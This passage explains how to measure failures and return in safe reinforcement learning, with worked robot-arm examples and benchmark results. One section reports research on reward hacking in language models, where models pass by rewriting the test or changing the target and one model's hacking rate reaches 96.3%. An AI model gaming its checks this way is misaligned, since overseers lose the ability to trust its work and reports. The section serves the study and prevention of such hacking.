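$\beta$ indicates which third of training the batches come from, and $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest.

If all ten episodes form a single batch, EMCC is $40/100=0.4$ for run A and $1/100=0.01$ for run B. Run A's score depends on how the episodes are grouped. With two batches of five, it is 0.2. With ten batches of one episode each, it is 0.04, and keeping only the worst tenth of those batches raises it to 0.4. Run B scores 0.01 in every case. When two algorithms use different batch sizes, their episodes should therefore be regrouped into equal batches before their scores are compared.

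A single clean step in the middle of run A's long contact would halve EMCC to 0.2, even if the number of costly steps stayed the same. A rattling glass could produce such a gap, so the interval for merging contacts into one event matters too. EMCC also depends on episode length, and the same two-second contact would score 0.1 in an episode of 400 steps. EMCC measures duration but not force. On several CRAX tasks, the cost grows with how far a robot enters a hazard or rises above a height limit, but EMCC would be the same for a shallow intrusion and a deep one of the same duration. It is useful to report the longest stretch in seconds alongside EMCC, with the peak force if a sensor exists.

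The two runs now differ on three of the five measures, and the kind of harm determines which difference matters.

| Measure | Run A | Run B | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure episodes (any contact) | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Each failure needs a repair or a replacement |
| Cost rate | 0.04 | 0.04 | Wear that adds up with every unsafe step |
| Signed violation | −0.2 | −0.2 | A shared allowance, where unused budget can offset excess |
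| Cumulative violation, per episode | 0.7 | 0 | Damage that begins above a tolerated amount |
| EMCC, one batch | 0.4 | 0.01 | Damage from uninterrupted exposure, such as overheating |

### Where EMCC and the cost rate disagree

Eckel and colleagues compared five algorithms on seven simulated tasks. Four were levels of their Circle2D task, in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. The other three came from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Two of the algorithms, TRPO-Lag and CPO, are *on-policy*, which means they learn only from data collected by the current policy. SAC-Lag, SAC-LB and WCSAC are *off-policy* and reuse stored data from earlier policies.

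In several comparisons, the algorithm with the lower cost rate had the higher EMCC. The last column gives the final policy's average cost in separate test episodes.

| Task (budget) | Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC in first, middle and last third | Final test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle (25) | TRPO-Lag | 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 | 74.7 |
| | SAC-Lag | 0.33 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 | 182.4 |
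| PointGoal (25) | CPO | 0.01 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.19 | 42.6 |
| | SAC-Lag | 0.06 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.10 | 57.1 |
| Circle2D, level 2 (5) | TRPO-Lag | 0.21 | 0.42, 0.18, 0.18 | 9.0 |
| | SAC-LB | 0.11 | 0.45, 0.57, 0.57 | 0 |

On PointCircle, SAC-Lag spent twice as large a share of its training in violation as TRPO-Lag, but its longest stretches of violation were shorter. Eckel and colleagues conclude that TRPO-Lag's exploration was more dangerous, particularly in the last two-thirds of training. That follows if the damage comes from long exposure. If each unsafe step instead does a fixed amount of harm, SAC-Lag did about twice as much. SAC-Lag's final policy also had a test cost more than seven times the budget.

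The Circle2D comparison raises more doubt about EMCC as a safety measure. In the later stages, TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms because it crossed the forbidden zone by the shortest path. TRPO-Lag repeated this short crossing in episode after episode. Its final policy spent 9 of a maximum 50 steps per episode in the zone, and 9/50 is 0.18, exactly its EMCC. SAC-LB made longer incursions during training but had about half the cost rate, and its final policy had no cost.

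Eckel and colleagues notice the problem and explain how to detect it. If EMCC is low and steady while cost per episode stays constant above the budget, the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy. This is sound advice, but it means EMCC alone is not enough to pick the safer algorithm.

They also report that EMCC falls over training for on-policy algorithms and shows no clear trend for off-policy ones. The first claim fits both on-policy algorithms in five of the seven tasks. On the easiest Circle2D level and on PointGoal, TRPO-Lag's EMCC ended slightly higher than it began. Among the off-policy algorithms, SAC-Lag showed the clearest rise, from 0.61 in the first third of training to 0.97 in the last, on the hopping robot. By then, the robot was over the speed limit for nearly the whole episode in its worst batches.

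Eckel and colleagues argue for EMCC partly on the grounds that brief crossings of a boundary teach the agent where the boundary is, while a long stay on the wrong side teaches it little. This is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate the effect. The cost signal is also the only record of damage in these tasks, so they cannot settle which ranking better reflects harm. The results do show that the two measures carry different information, and that an evaluator who reports only one can miss a large difference between runs.

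### A fall in success after fine-tuning begins

Early performance collapse needs a different column of the log, the success rate. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, a paper on stable fine-tuning, measure it as the drop from the initial success rate $S_0$ to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps of online training:

$$\text{Early collapse}=S_0-\min_{0\le t\le 100{,}000}S_t .$$

An arm that starts at 70% and falls to 15% scores 0.55, whether or not it later recovers. Runs A and B have no score because their logs contain only costs. The measure suits situations where people depend on the agent's work while it learns, such as on a packing line.

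A low score can mean that the policy had little performance to lose. On one of Cho and colleagues' maze tasks, an older algorithm called IQL scored a perfect 0.00 because it started from a success rate of 0.00, so they caution readers to check the initial success rate. The score also leaves out how long the collapse lasted, so a policy that failed for one test can receive the same score as one that failed for 80,000 steps.

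The length of the window can matter too. Extending it from 100,000 to 400,000 steps left the average score of most methods unchanged, which supports the view that collapses happen early. The paper's own method was an exception, with its drop rising from 0.03 to 0.22 on one kitchen task. The method keeps the policy close to its starting point and gradually loosens this restraint. On that task the loosening takes 160,000 steps, so the 100,000-step window ends before the restraint does. Evaluators testing such a method should extend the window past the point where the restraint ends.

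The lowest of many noisy test results will be below the policy's true success rate even if the policy never gets worse. Suppose the true rate stays at 70%, and the team tests the policy 20 times with 20 episodes each. On average, the lowest result will be about 19 points below 70%, which looks like a moderate collapse. Using more episodes per test reduces this drop, and running the same schedule of tests on the frozen starting policy shows how large a drop to expect from chance.

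### Training episodes or test episodes

All these formulas can be applied to costs or success rates from either the exploring policy or the test policy, and papers differ in which they use. Ray and colleagues count the agent's experience during training, whereas Tomilin and colleagues compute cumulative violation from *evaluated* cost, measured at intervals during training. Their measure therefore estimates how far over budget each successive policy was when tested, and does not count the violations that occurred while the agent was collecting data.

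For a real robot arm, the exploring policy's record has to come first, but a team can apply the same formula to both sets of episodes and label each result.

The difference between training and test costs depends on the algorithm. In Li and colleagues' experiments with COX-Q, the algorithm introduced in their paper on optimistic exploration, the two costs are identical for the on-policy methods, but only if those methods also sample actions at random during testing.

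COX-Q is off-policy and doesn't rely on random noise alone to explore. When it collects data, it shifts its actions towards higher predicted reward, and it limits the shift when predicted cost would exceed the budget. Li and colleagues therefore plot training cost and test cost separately. On walking tasks with a speed limit, COX-Q's test cost quickly fell close to zero, while its training cost generally stayed near the budget. Test cost alone would have made exploration look almost free of violations.

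Their driving experiments show how much the choice can change a ranking. They trained five algorithms for 512,000 steps at a simulated intersection without traffic lights, then ran 2,000 test episodes with each. The table gives the counts of collisions and departures from the road.

| Algorithm | Unsafe events in test | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 205 | 4,969 |
| SACLag | 35 | 1,755 |
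| CAL | 24 | 739 |
| TQC-ORAC | 19 | 3,589 |
| COX-Q | 14 | 1,123 |

TQC-ORAC, which explores optimistically without a limit on training cost, ranked second in testing and second to last in training. CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training but ranked third in testing. Readers can use the columns to compare algorithms, but not to compare training with testing, because one column counts events over a fixed number of episodes and the other over a fixed number of steps. Li and colleagues trained each algorithm only once on these tasks, so another run might change the order of algorithms with similar results.

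The training column also leaves out the first 5,120 steps. They are only 1% of the run, but an agent starting from scratch has learned the least about the road then. A team fine-tuning a real arm should include those steps, because a glass broken in the first minute matters as much as one broken later.

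## Reading failures and return together

Neither failure measures nor return can rank learners alone. An arm that is switched off never breaks a glass, so its failure count, cost rate, cumulative violation and EMCC are all zero, and no working arm can do better on any of them. An arm trained without regard for the wall may deliver the most glasses, and it would then rank first by return.

In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot called Doggo on six tasks with safety constraints. PPO with an adjustable penalty for cost had a cost rate 78% lower than that of ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, but its return was 0.0 on a scale where ordinary PPO scores 1. The robot had not learned to do its tasks, so the method would look successful only if judged by its cost rate alone.

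CRAX reports the opposite case on a task where a simulated humanoid has to walk without breaking a speed limit. Ordinary PPO finished with a return of 5,376 and a cost of 1,153 per episode, 46 times the budget of 25. The best method that finished within the budget had a return of 2,443. On another CRAX task, pushing a block past hazards, safety barely reduced return. The FOCOPS algorithm had a return of 64.3 at a cost of 24.4, while ordinary PPO had a return of 64.5 at a cost of 227.7. Readers need both return and cost to tell these situations apart.

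### Return at the end and return along the way

*Final return* is the average return of the finished policy. It matters most when the agent will work for a long time after training. *Return earned during training* is the total return over all training episodes. It matters when the agent does useful work while it learns, as a robot arm on a packing line would.

Suppose two pretrained arms both start with a return of 70 per episode and finish 1,000 training episodes at 90. One climbs steadily to 90 over the first 100 episodes and stays there. The other stays at 70 for 900 episodes and climbs steadily over the last 100. Their final returns are equal, but the early learner's total return is 89,000 and the late learner's is 71,000.

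Totals like these depend on the scale of the reward, so researchers cannot average them over tasks. Tomilin and colleagues deal with this in CRAX by dividing by the best result on each task. Their *reward efficiency* is

$$\text{RewEff}=\frac{1}{R^{\star}\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\hat R(t)\,dt,$$

where $\hat R(t)$ is the policy's measured return per episode after $t$ steps of training, and $R^{\star}$ is the highest final return that any of the compared methods reached on the task. The integral is the area under the learning curve. The score is that area as a share of what a method would have had if it had performed at $R^{\star}$ from the first step. Tomilin and colleagues leave ordinary PPO out when they choose $R^{\star}$, because on tasks where safety is expensive its high return would push all the other scores towards zero.

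With $R^{\star}=90$, the early learner scores 0.99 and the late learner 0.79. An arm that learned nothing and stayed at 70 would score 0.78, so a fairly high score doesn't show that an arm learned much. This problem hardly arises in CRAX's main comparison, where the agents start from scratch. In online fine-tuning the starting policy may already be good, so a report should give the frozen starting policy's score next to the others.

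Reward efficiency also depends on which methods are compared. Adding a method with a final return of 120 would lower the two arms' scores to 0.74 and 0.59, even though their own returns were unchanged. Tomilin and colleagues therefore tell readers to treat it as a relative score. They add that the best method on each task scores close to 1 by construction, but this is true only if that method also learns early. A method whose return rose steadily from zero to the best final return would score 0.5.

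It is also unclear whether the curves include exploration noise, because the paper defines the score using "evaluated" return, but an appendix describes the reported rewards and costs as sums from training episodes.

### Fast learning and overshoot in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues computed reward efficiency and cumulative violation for four algorithms on the easiest level of each of CRAX's eight tasks. They trained each algorithm ten times per task, for 500 million steps each time. PPOLag is the version of PPO with an adjustable penalty for cost. PPOPID adjusts the same penalty with a controller designed to reduce swings in the penalty. P3O increases a penalty coefficient whenever the policy breaks the constraint, and FOCOPS limits how far each update can move the policy.

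P3O learned fastest on average, with a mean reward efficiency of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. It also had the highest cumulative violation on five of the eight tasks. Two others were ties because none of the four algorithms ever went over budget, and Point Circle was the only task where another algorithm had a higher cumulative violation.

P3O learned faster and broke the constraint more, but the comparison cannot establish that it learned faster because of the violations, since the algorithms differ in other ways too. PPOLag and PPOPID, which are much more alike, had similar average efficiency, yet PPOPID had the lower violation on every task where either went over budget. In this pair, at least, less overshoot did not require much slower learning.

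On Humanoid Velocity, a humanoid walking task, three of the four methods exceeded the budget during training but finished within it. The table also lists their returns.

| Method | Final return | Final cost (budget 25) | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 2,443 | 12.0 | went over budget |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 14.3 | went over budget |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | average overshoot larger than the whole budget |
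| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | stayed within budget |

FOCOPS never went over budget, but its return is less than a tenth of PPOLag's, so it stayed within budget mostly because the humanoid barely learned the task. P3O overshot the budget the most and still finished with a lower return than PPOLag or PPOPID, so any speed it gained from the risk did not last.

FOCOPS is overly cautious on some tasks, but it was the most efficient of the four methods on three, including block pushing, so an average over all eight tasks would misrepresent it. The ranking also depends on tuning. In shorter experiments on block pushing, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a limit on the size of PPO's updates from 0.3 to 0.1. The returns of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O rose from 25–34 to about 81, which put all three ahead of FOCOPS, with costs still close to the budget.

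### Ranking runs on two numbers

Suppose a team fine-tunes the glass-pushing arm in three ways, for 1,000 episodes each, and also runs the pretrained policy for 1,000 episodes without further training. The results below are invented and include the switched-off arm for comparison.

| Run | Final return | Failure episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 5 |
| C | 75 | 20 |
| Pretrained policy, no further training | 70 | 2 |
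| Arm switched off | 0 | 0 |

The least controversial step is to plot return against failures and mark the *dominated* runs. One run dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. B dominates C because it has a higher return and fewer failures, so anyone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose C. No other run is dominated.

Reading the plot requires no judgment about how bad a failure is, but the plot often rules out few of the options. It can't even rule out the switched-off arm unless some useful run has no failures at all. The pretrained policy is a more informative reference point than the switched-off arm, because a team that doesn't fine-tune will usually keep the policy it already has. If a fine-tuned arm ends up with a lower return than that policy and has broken more glasses, the team would have done better not to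 fine-tune it.

Ray and colleagues propose a rule for comparing agents in Safety Gym. Any agent whose final policy exceeds the cost budget ranks below every agent whose final policy stays within it. Among agents within the budget that have trained for the same number of steps, one ranks above another if it does better on either final return or cost rate over training and no worse on the other. Applying the rule therefore requires each agent's final return, final cost and cost rate over the whole run.

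The table illustrates this with the paper's own results, averaged over 18 tasks and given relative to ordinary PPO. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore cost. The two versions marked "Lagrangian" add an adjustable penalty, and CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above budget | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
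| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

On a plot of return against cost rate, none of the five algorithms is dominated, because every algorithm with a higher return also has a higher cost rate. The budget requirement removes TRPO, PPO and CPO. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian remain because Ray and colleagues accept a final violation within noise of zero. On the six tasks with the simplest robot, however, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates PPO-Lagrangian, with a return of 0.565 against 0.348 and a cost rate of 0.274 against 0.278. The difference in cost rate is tiny, and Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm only three times per task.

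The rule is strict about safety but sets no minimum return. On the Doggo tasks, it ranks PPO-Lagrangian, which had a return of zero, above CPO, which reached 0.552 but exceeded the budget. That order is right if exceeding the budget is unacceptable, but it only identifies the less harmful robot. A team that needs the work done still can't use either one. Adding a minimum return, such as that of the pretrained policy, would make it clear that neither robot is good enough.

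A simpler method is to set a limit on failures and rank everything below it by return. For the invented runs, a limit of 3 failures selects the pretrained policy, a limit of 10 selects B, and a limit of 50 selects A. The result depends on the limit, so the team should set it before training.

Tomilin and colleagues use a version of this method to summarise results on CRAX. On each task, the method with the highest return among those with a final cost under the limit of 25 wins. Across 24 combinations of task and difficulty, P3O had the most wins, 8, although it met the limit in only 71%. PPOLag met the limit in 96% but won only twice.

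When methods must stay within a cost limit, a tiny difference in cost can decide which one wins. On the easiest level of Point Goal, a navigation task, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, while PPOLag had a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. PPOLag won despite its lower return because only its cost was within the limit, and the two costs differed by 0.2, less than 1% of the budget. Reporting the margin alongside the ranking would let readers see when this happens.

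CRAX's wins also depend only on the final policy, so P3O isn't penalized for exceeding the limit during training. For a real arm, the limit should apply to failures during training. With that change, setting a limit and then ranking by return is probably the best default, because a laboratory is more likely to know how many broken glasses it can tolerate than how much return each one is worth. The plot should accompany the ranking so that readers with a different limit can see which method wins under it.

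Another option is to divide task successes by constraint violations, as does *Recovery RL* (2021), which introduced a method that hands control to a separate policy when it predicts danger. This ratio is easy to understand when violations are common. If run A delivered the glass in 850 of its training episodes and run B in 780, A had about 21 successes per failure and B had 156.

The ratio is unreliable when failures are rare, which is what safe exploration is meant to achieve. If B had only one failure, its score would be 780, and a second failure would cut it to 390. With no failures, the ratio is undefined. Adding 1 to both counts avoids dividing by zero, but then an arm that delivered only 30 glasses and broke none would score 31, ahead of run A, which delivered 850 and would score 21. A team that reports the ratio should print both counts beside it.

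### Putting a price on a failure

One can also subtract a fixed penalty from the return for each failure and rank runs by the result. The objections that Ray and colleagues raise apply to training an agent on this penalized return, chiefly that nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce the required level of safety.

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, show how large that problem can be. HASARD is a set of six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which the agent learns from what it sees on the screen. The PPOCost method multiplies the cost by a fixed factor and subtracts the result from the reward. They tried four factors on the easiest level of every task. The table shows the cost and the return, before the penalty is subtracted, on three of the tasks. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and must avoid poison. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets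 at enemies near neutral bystanders. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down a cave, where falling can hurt it.

| Penalty factor | Remedy Rush: return, cost | Collateral Damage: return, cost | Precipice Plunge: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.9, 50.5 | 109.6, 41.3 | 610, 408 |
| 0.5 | 57.0, 23.1 | 86.7, 33.2 | 442, 399 |
| 1 | 18.3, 6.0 | 64.8, 24.6 | 197, 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.0, 0.03 | 30.4, 8.6 | 203, 1.2 |

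The right factor for one task is a poor guide to the right factor for another. In Remedy Rush, raising the factor from 1 to 2 produced an agent that collected almost nothing. In Precipice Plunge, the same change made little difference, because the large drop in cost had already come between 0.5 and 1. In Collateral Damage, the agent still earned return at a factor of 2, but its cost was also far from zero. At that factor, return was close to zero on three of the six tasks.

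These figures are suitable only for comparisons within the sweep. On a weapon-collecting task called Armament Burden, a factor of 1 gave a return of 0.13 in the sweep but 5.47 in HASARD's main results, and HASARD does not explain the difference.

A fixed penalty per failure causes less trouble when an evaluator uses it to score finished runs. The penalty doesn't affect training, so it can't lead the agent to do nothing, and the evaluator can try many values without retraining. Instead of choosing one value, the evaluator can find the penalty at which the ranking changes and judge whether a real failure should count for more or less than that.

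Take runs A and B from the invented table. A's final policy earns 10 more per episode, but A had 35 more failures during training. If the arm will work for $M$ episodes after training, and neither policy fails during them, the break-even price of a failure is

$$k^{*}=\frac{M\,(R_A-R_B)}{F_A-F_B}.$$

Here $R$ is final return and $F$ is the number of training failures. Over 1,000 later episodes, the break-even point is $1000\times10/35$, or about 286 units of return per failure. A is the better run only if a failure is less harmful than losing that much return. If a unit of return is worth one cent, the break-even cost of a failure is \$2.86. That might cover a cheap glass but not an hour of a technician's time, and it can't sensibly be compared with an injured hand.

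The answer depends heavily on how long the arm will work. The break-even penalty is about 29 for 100 later episodes and about 2,857 for 10,000. A long working life makes a training run with extra failures easier to justify, provided that those failures stop when training ends.

If the final policies fail at different rates, the denominator has to include failures after training. If A's final policy fails in 1% of episodes and B's in 0.5%, A has 5 more failures over 1,000 episodes after training, and the break-even penalty per failure falls to 250. However long the arm works, the penalty cannot rise above 2,000, which is the 10 extra units of return per episode divided by the 0.005 extra failures per episode. The numerator should also include return earned during training. If A had earned 5 more per episode than B over 1,000 training episodes, the original penalty of 286 would rise to 429.

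The calculation assumes that every failure is equally bad and that someone has the right to accept failures in exchange for higher return. Broken glasses roughly fit these assumptions as long as the laboratory has spares. A limit on failures is more appropriate for injuries, or for any failure that would end the project.

### When a failure raises the reward

For a robot arm, breaking the glass usually ends the attempt and lowers the return, so a drop in return is some evidence of failure. In language models trained by reinforcement learning, a failure can increase the reward. *Reward hacking* means getting the reward without doing the task, for example by editing the program that checks the answer. The training reward then rises as the problem gets worse.

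In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment where they could measure this exactly. The model has to combine numbers to reach a target, such as 3, 5 and 7 to make 22. It receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, and it can change both. It can pass by writing $3\times5+7$, by changing the target to something easier, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The training reward depends on passing the test, with a small part for formatting. A separate check, which the researchers kept out of training, compares the answer with the original problem. They count an attempt as a hack if it passes the test but fails this check.

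Every attempt that passes the test is therefore either a real solution or a hack. A curve that shows only the pass rate combines the two, so it could rise because the model is getting better at arithmetic or because it has stopped doing arithmetic and is hacking the test instead.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight existing models, six improved at the real task and two learned to hack. They then took models that had not learned to hack and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 example answers from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, started reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero and reached 96.3% in the final evaluation, so at most 3.7% of its attempts can have been real solutions that passed. Its training reward rose during the same period.

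The hacking rate can also mislead on its own. When testing whether the habit carried over to ordinary programming problems, the team calculated the rate only among answers that passed the tests visible to the model. Otherwise, as they point out, a model that failed every test would have a hacking rate of zero and appear trustworthy, just as the switched-off arm appears safe.

The same point applies to the team's attempts to stop the hacking. They tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and every one reduced hacking to below 20%. But a strict instruction not to touch the tests also reduced the rate of real solutions to zero, although it would have looked like a success on the hacking rate alone. A milder wording left that rate near 40%. Removing the hacks from the example answers beforehand gave the best result, keeping hacking near zero and producing real solutions in about 78% of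 attempts.

A fixed penalty worked better in Countdown-Code than in HASARD. An attempt that passed by hacking earned $1-p$ instead of 1, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more, and the rate of real solutions recovered and kept improving. This is probably because a penalised hack still earned more than a failed attempt, and a real solution earned the most, so the model always had an incentive to keep trying. In HASARD, a risky attempt could leave the agent with less than zero, so doing nothing was the better choice. Khalifa and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their penalty also had an unusual advantage because every hack in this environment requires changing a file, which a program can detect without error.

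Engineers need both curves for the whole of training, because a reading at the start does not alone predict what will follow. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models learning to write code and found that the initial hacking rate alone does not determine when hacking becomes dominant. The timing varied substantially between training recipes and even between repeated runs.

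## Comparing two runs fairly

The same training recipe can produce quite different curves when repeated, so a difference between two runs does not by itself show that one method is safer. The difference may also come from the starting policy, the length of training, the amount of tuning, or luck. A fair comparison keeps the first three as equal as possible and repeats the training often enough to estimate how much luck matters.

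### What both runs should share

Both learners should start from the same pretrained policy, since a robot arm that already pushes gently will break fewer glasses under any method. In the simulated experiments in *Failure-Aware RL*, Li and colleagues started their own algorithm and the rival safe-learning algorithms from the same pretrained policy. A result from one starting policy may not hold for another, so a team with several pretrained policies can fine-tune each one with both methods and compare the results for each policy.

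The runs also need the same failure definition and the same time limit per episode. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) trained one algorithm on Mountain Car, a simulated task where a weak car must climb a hill, with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits cut off the worst episodes, which made the algorithm look better and less variable.

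Different scoring rules can reverse a ranking. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-examined results on 26 Atari video games. The published score of an algorithm called CURL was the maximum of several results, whereas the usual protocol reports performance at the end of training. CURL had appeared to beat another algorithm, DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, it came out far ahead. A team could similarly make a run look safer than it was by reporting only the stretch with the fewest failures.

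Copying a baseline's numbers from an earlier paper is risky even when the task looks the same. Tomilin and colleagues set up a walking task in CRAX and its Safety-Gymnasium original with the same type of robot, speed limit and cost budget, then trained PPOLag ten times on each. Return levelled off after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and the CRAX version overshot the cost budget less. The two setups still differed in several ways, including how the simulators handle contacts and details of the PPO versions such as network size. A team should therefore run the baseline itself, with its own code and equipment.

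The team should fix the length of training in advance and keep the whole curve for every run. If it picks the stopping point afterwards, it can pick one where its own method happens to lead.

### Steps, episodes and working hours

Suppose two arms each train for a million steps. An episode with a failure ends after 100 steps, and any other episode lasts 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, each arm's failure rate stays constant.

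| | Arm that fails in half its episodes | Arm that fails in a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average episode length | 300 steps | 460 steps |
| Episodes in a million steps | 3,333 | 2,174 |
| Failure episodes | 1,667 | 217 |
| Failures per episode | 50% | 10% |

The failure counts differ 7.7-fold, but the failure rates differ only 5-fold. Each failure cuts an episode short, so the careless arm has time for more attempts and therefore more failures. In general, with failure rate $p$, $N$ steps, and average lengths $\ell_f$ for failed episodes and $\ell_s$ for the rest, the count is

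$$F=\frac{pN}{p\,\ell_f+(1-p)\,\ell_s}.$$

Failure counts can also understate the difference between two runs. If a successful delivery takes 100 steps, but an arm that fails keeps scraping the glass along the wall until time runs out at step 500, the runs have 1,667 and 714 failures. That is only a 2.3-fold difference, although the failure rates are still 50% and 10%.

Both numbers are useful. The count is how many glasses the laboratory will lose in a million steps of practice, and the rate is how often an attempt goes wrong. If a report gives the number of failures but not the number of episodes, readers cannot work out the rate.

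Giving both arms the same number of episodes creates a different problem. In 1,000 episodes, the careless arm gets 300,000 steps of experience and the careful arm gets 460,000, about 50% more. Patterson and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one agent explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode while another reaches the goal in 100. By the second episode, the first agent may look like the faster learner, but it has had far more practice. They use a fixed number of steps to measure how well an agent performs while it learns.

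On a real robot, hours also matter. At 20 steps per second, a million steps take about 14 hours. If someone needs five minutes to clear up after each failure, repairs add 139 hours for the careless arm and 18 for the careful one. With a fixed amount of laboratory time, the careful arm could train for nearly five times as many steps. Steps are still the better main budget for comparing how the methods learn, but hours include the time spent on repairs.

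Two runs with the same number of steps can involve different amounts of learning, because off-policy algorithms reuse stored data. When Tomilin and colleagues compared the off-policy algorithm SAC with PPO, they gave both 500 million steps and set SAC to use each step about 16 times on average. On one task SAC took 41 minutes and PPO took 13. Extra computation does no physical damage, so a robotics team may gladly accept it, but the team should report how often each method reuses its data.

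A laboratory sometimes stops a run early because it has no glasses left. If a run stops at its tenth broken glass, its failure count cannot exceed ten, however quickly the glasses broke. The report should include such a run and give the step at which it stopped, because leaving it out would remove the worst run from the average.

### Tuning and the failures it causes

Learning algorithms have settings that people choose by trial and error, and giving every method the same values is not necessarily fair. On CRAX's block-pushing task, a smaller limit on PPO's updates was enough to put PPOLag ahead of FOCOPS. Another setting, the entropy coefficient, controls how strongly training encourages random actions. When Tomilin and colleagues raised it from 0.005 to 0.02, PPOLag's return rose from 25.3 to 70.1 and FOCOPS's fell from 50.3 to 29.3, so using either value for both methods would have favoured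 one of them.

It is fairer to tune each method with the same number of trial settings and the same number of runs per setting, and to disclose the ranges searched. Patterson and colleagues recommend searching over settings first, then running a separate experiment on the chosen one. The final experiment should use new runs because the best score in a noisy search is usually partly due to luck. For example, suppose ten equally good settings get three runs each, and return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-looking setting will then score about 9 points too high on average.

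Unlike tuning in a simulator, which takes only computing time, tuning on a real arm breaks things. A team that tries 12 settings and breaks 15 glasses with each has broken 180 before the final run, in which it breaks 5. The 5 fairly describes the tuned method, but anyone who plans to tune it on another robot should expect to break closer to 185. Both numbers belong in the report, along with any failures the team staged to collect training data.

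### When a run has no failures

Suppose a team freezes the final policy, tests it in 50 independent episodes, and sees no failure. The true failure rate need not be zero. If the rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the usual 95% upper bound,

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 50 episodes, the bound on the failure rate is about 5.8%, so a policy that breaks a glass in one attempt out of 20 could have produced a test with no failures. Showing that the rate is under 1% takes 299 episodes without a failure. The bound is roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of episodes.

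One failure in 50 episodes raises the upper bound to 9.1%. Showing that the failure rate is under 1% takes 473 episodes if one fails, compared with 299 if none do. Papers differ in how they state uncertainty. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, so its upper limit for 50 episodes without a failure is 7.1%.

Small failure counts are even less informative for comparing two policies. Suppose one policy fails in none of its 50 test episodes and another fails in three of its 50. If the two were equally safe, there would be about a 24% chance that all three failures came from the same policy. The split would have to be six to none for that chance to fall below 5%.

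### Why these bounds mislead during training

The formulas assume that every episode has the same chance of failure and that episodes are independent. Both assumptions can roughly hold for a frozen policy with random starting positions, but neither holds for the episodes in a training log.

The failure rate changes because the policy changes. If an arm has 20 failures in its first 200 episodes and none in the next 800, the pooled rate is 2%, and the textbook interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The early policy failed 10% of the time, well outside that interval, and the later ones failed far less often. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, likewise points out that pooling tests from several stages of training does not turn the results into draws from a single success probability.

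Failures also cluster within runs. An arm that learns to push too hard will keep doing so until training corrects it. Researchers call each independent repetition of training a *seed*, after the number that starts the random number generator. Suppose we train ten seeds for 100 episodes each, and nine have no failures while the tenth has 30. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent gives a failure rate of 3%, with an interval from 2% to 4.3%. This interval is too narrow because all 30 failures came from one run, and ten new runs might include three such runs or none.

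The size of the error follows from a simple model. With $m$ seeds and $N$ episodes per seed, let $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ be the variance between seeds and $\sigma^2_{\text{ep}}$ the variance between episodes within a seed. The average over all episodes has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{ep}}}{mN},$$

whereas treating all episodes as independent gives $(\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}+\sigma^2_{\text{ep}})/(mN)$. As *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) explains for data with a further level, the mistake shrinks the seeds' contribution by the number of observations per seed. Take five seeds of 200 episodes, an average failure rate of 5%, and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between seeds. The correct standard error is about 1.5 points, and the naive one is about 0.7.

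The remedy is to treat the seed as the unit. The team computes one number for each seed, such as its failure rate in the first third of training. It then draws the same number of seeds at random, with replacement, and averages them. After repeating this 10,000 times, it reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. This procedure is called a *bootstrap*. For the ten seeds above, it gives a range from 0 to 9%, which is much wider than 2% to 4.3% and more honest. (The lower end is still impossible, since failures did occur. Ten seeds are too few to pin down a problem that appeared in one of them.)

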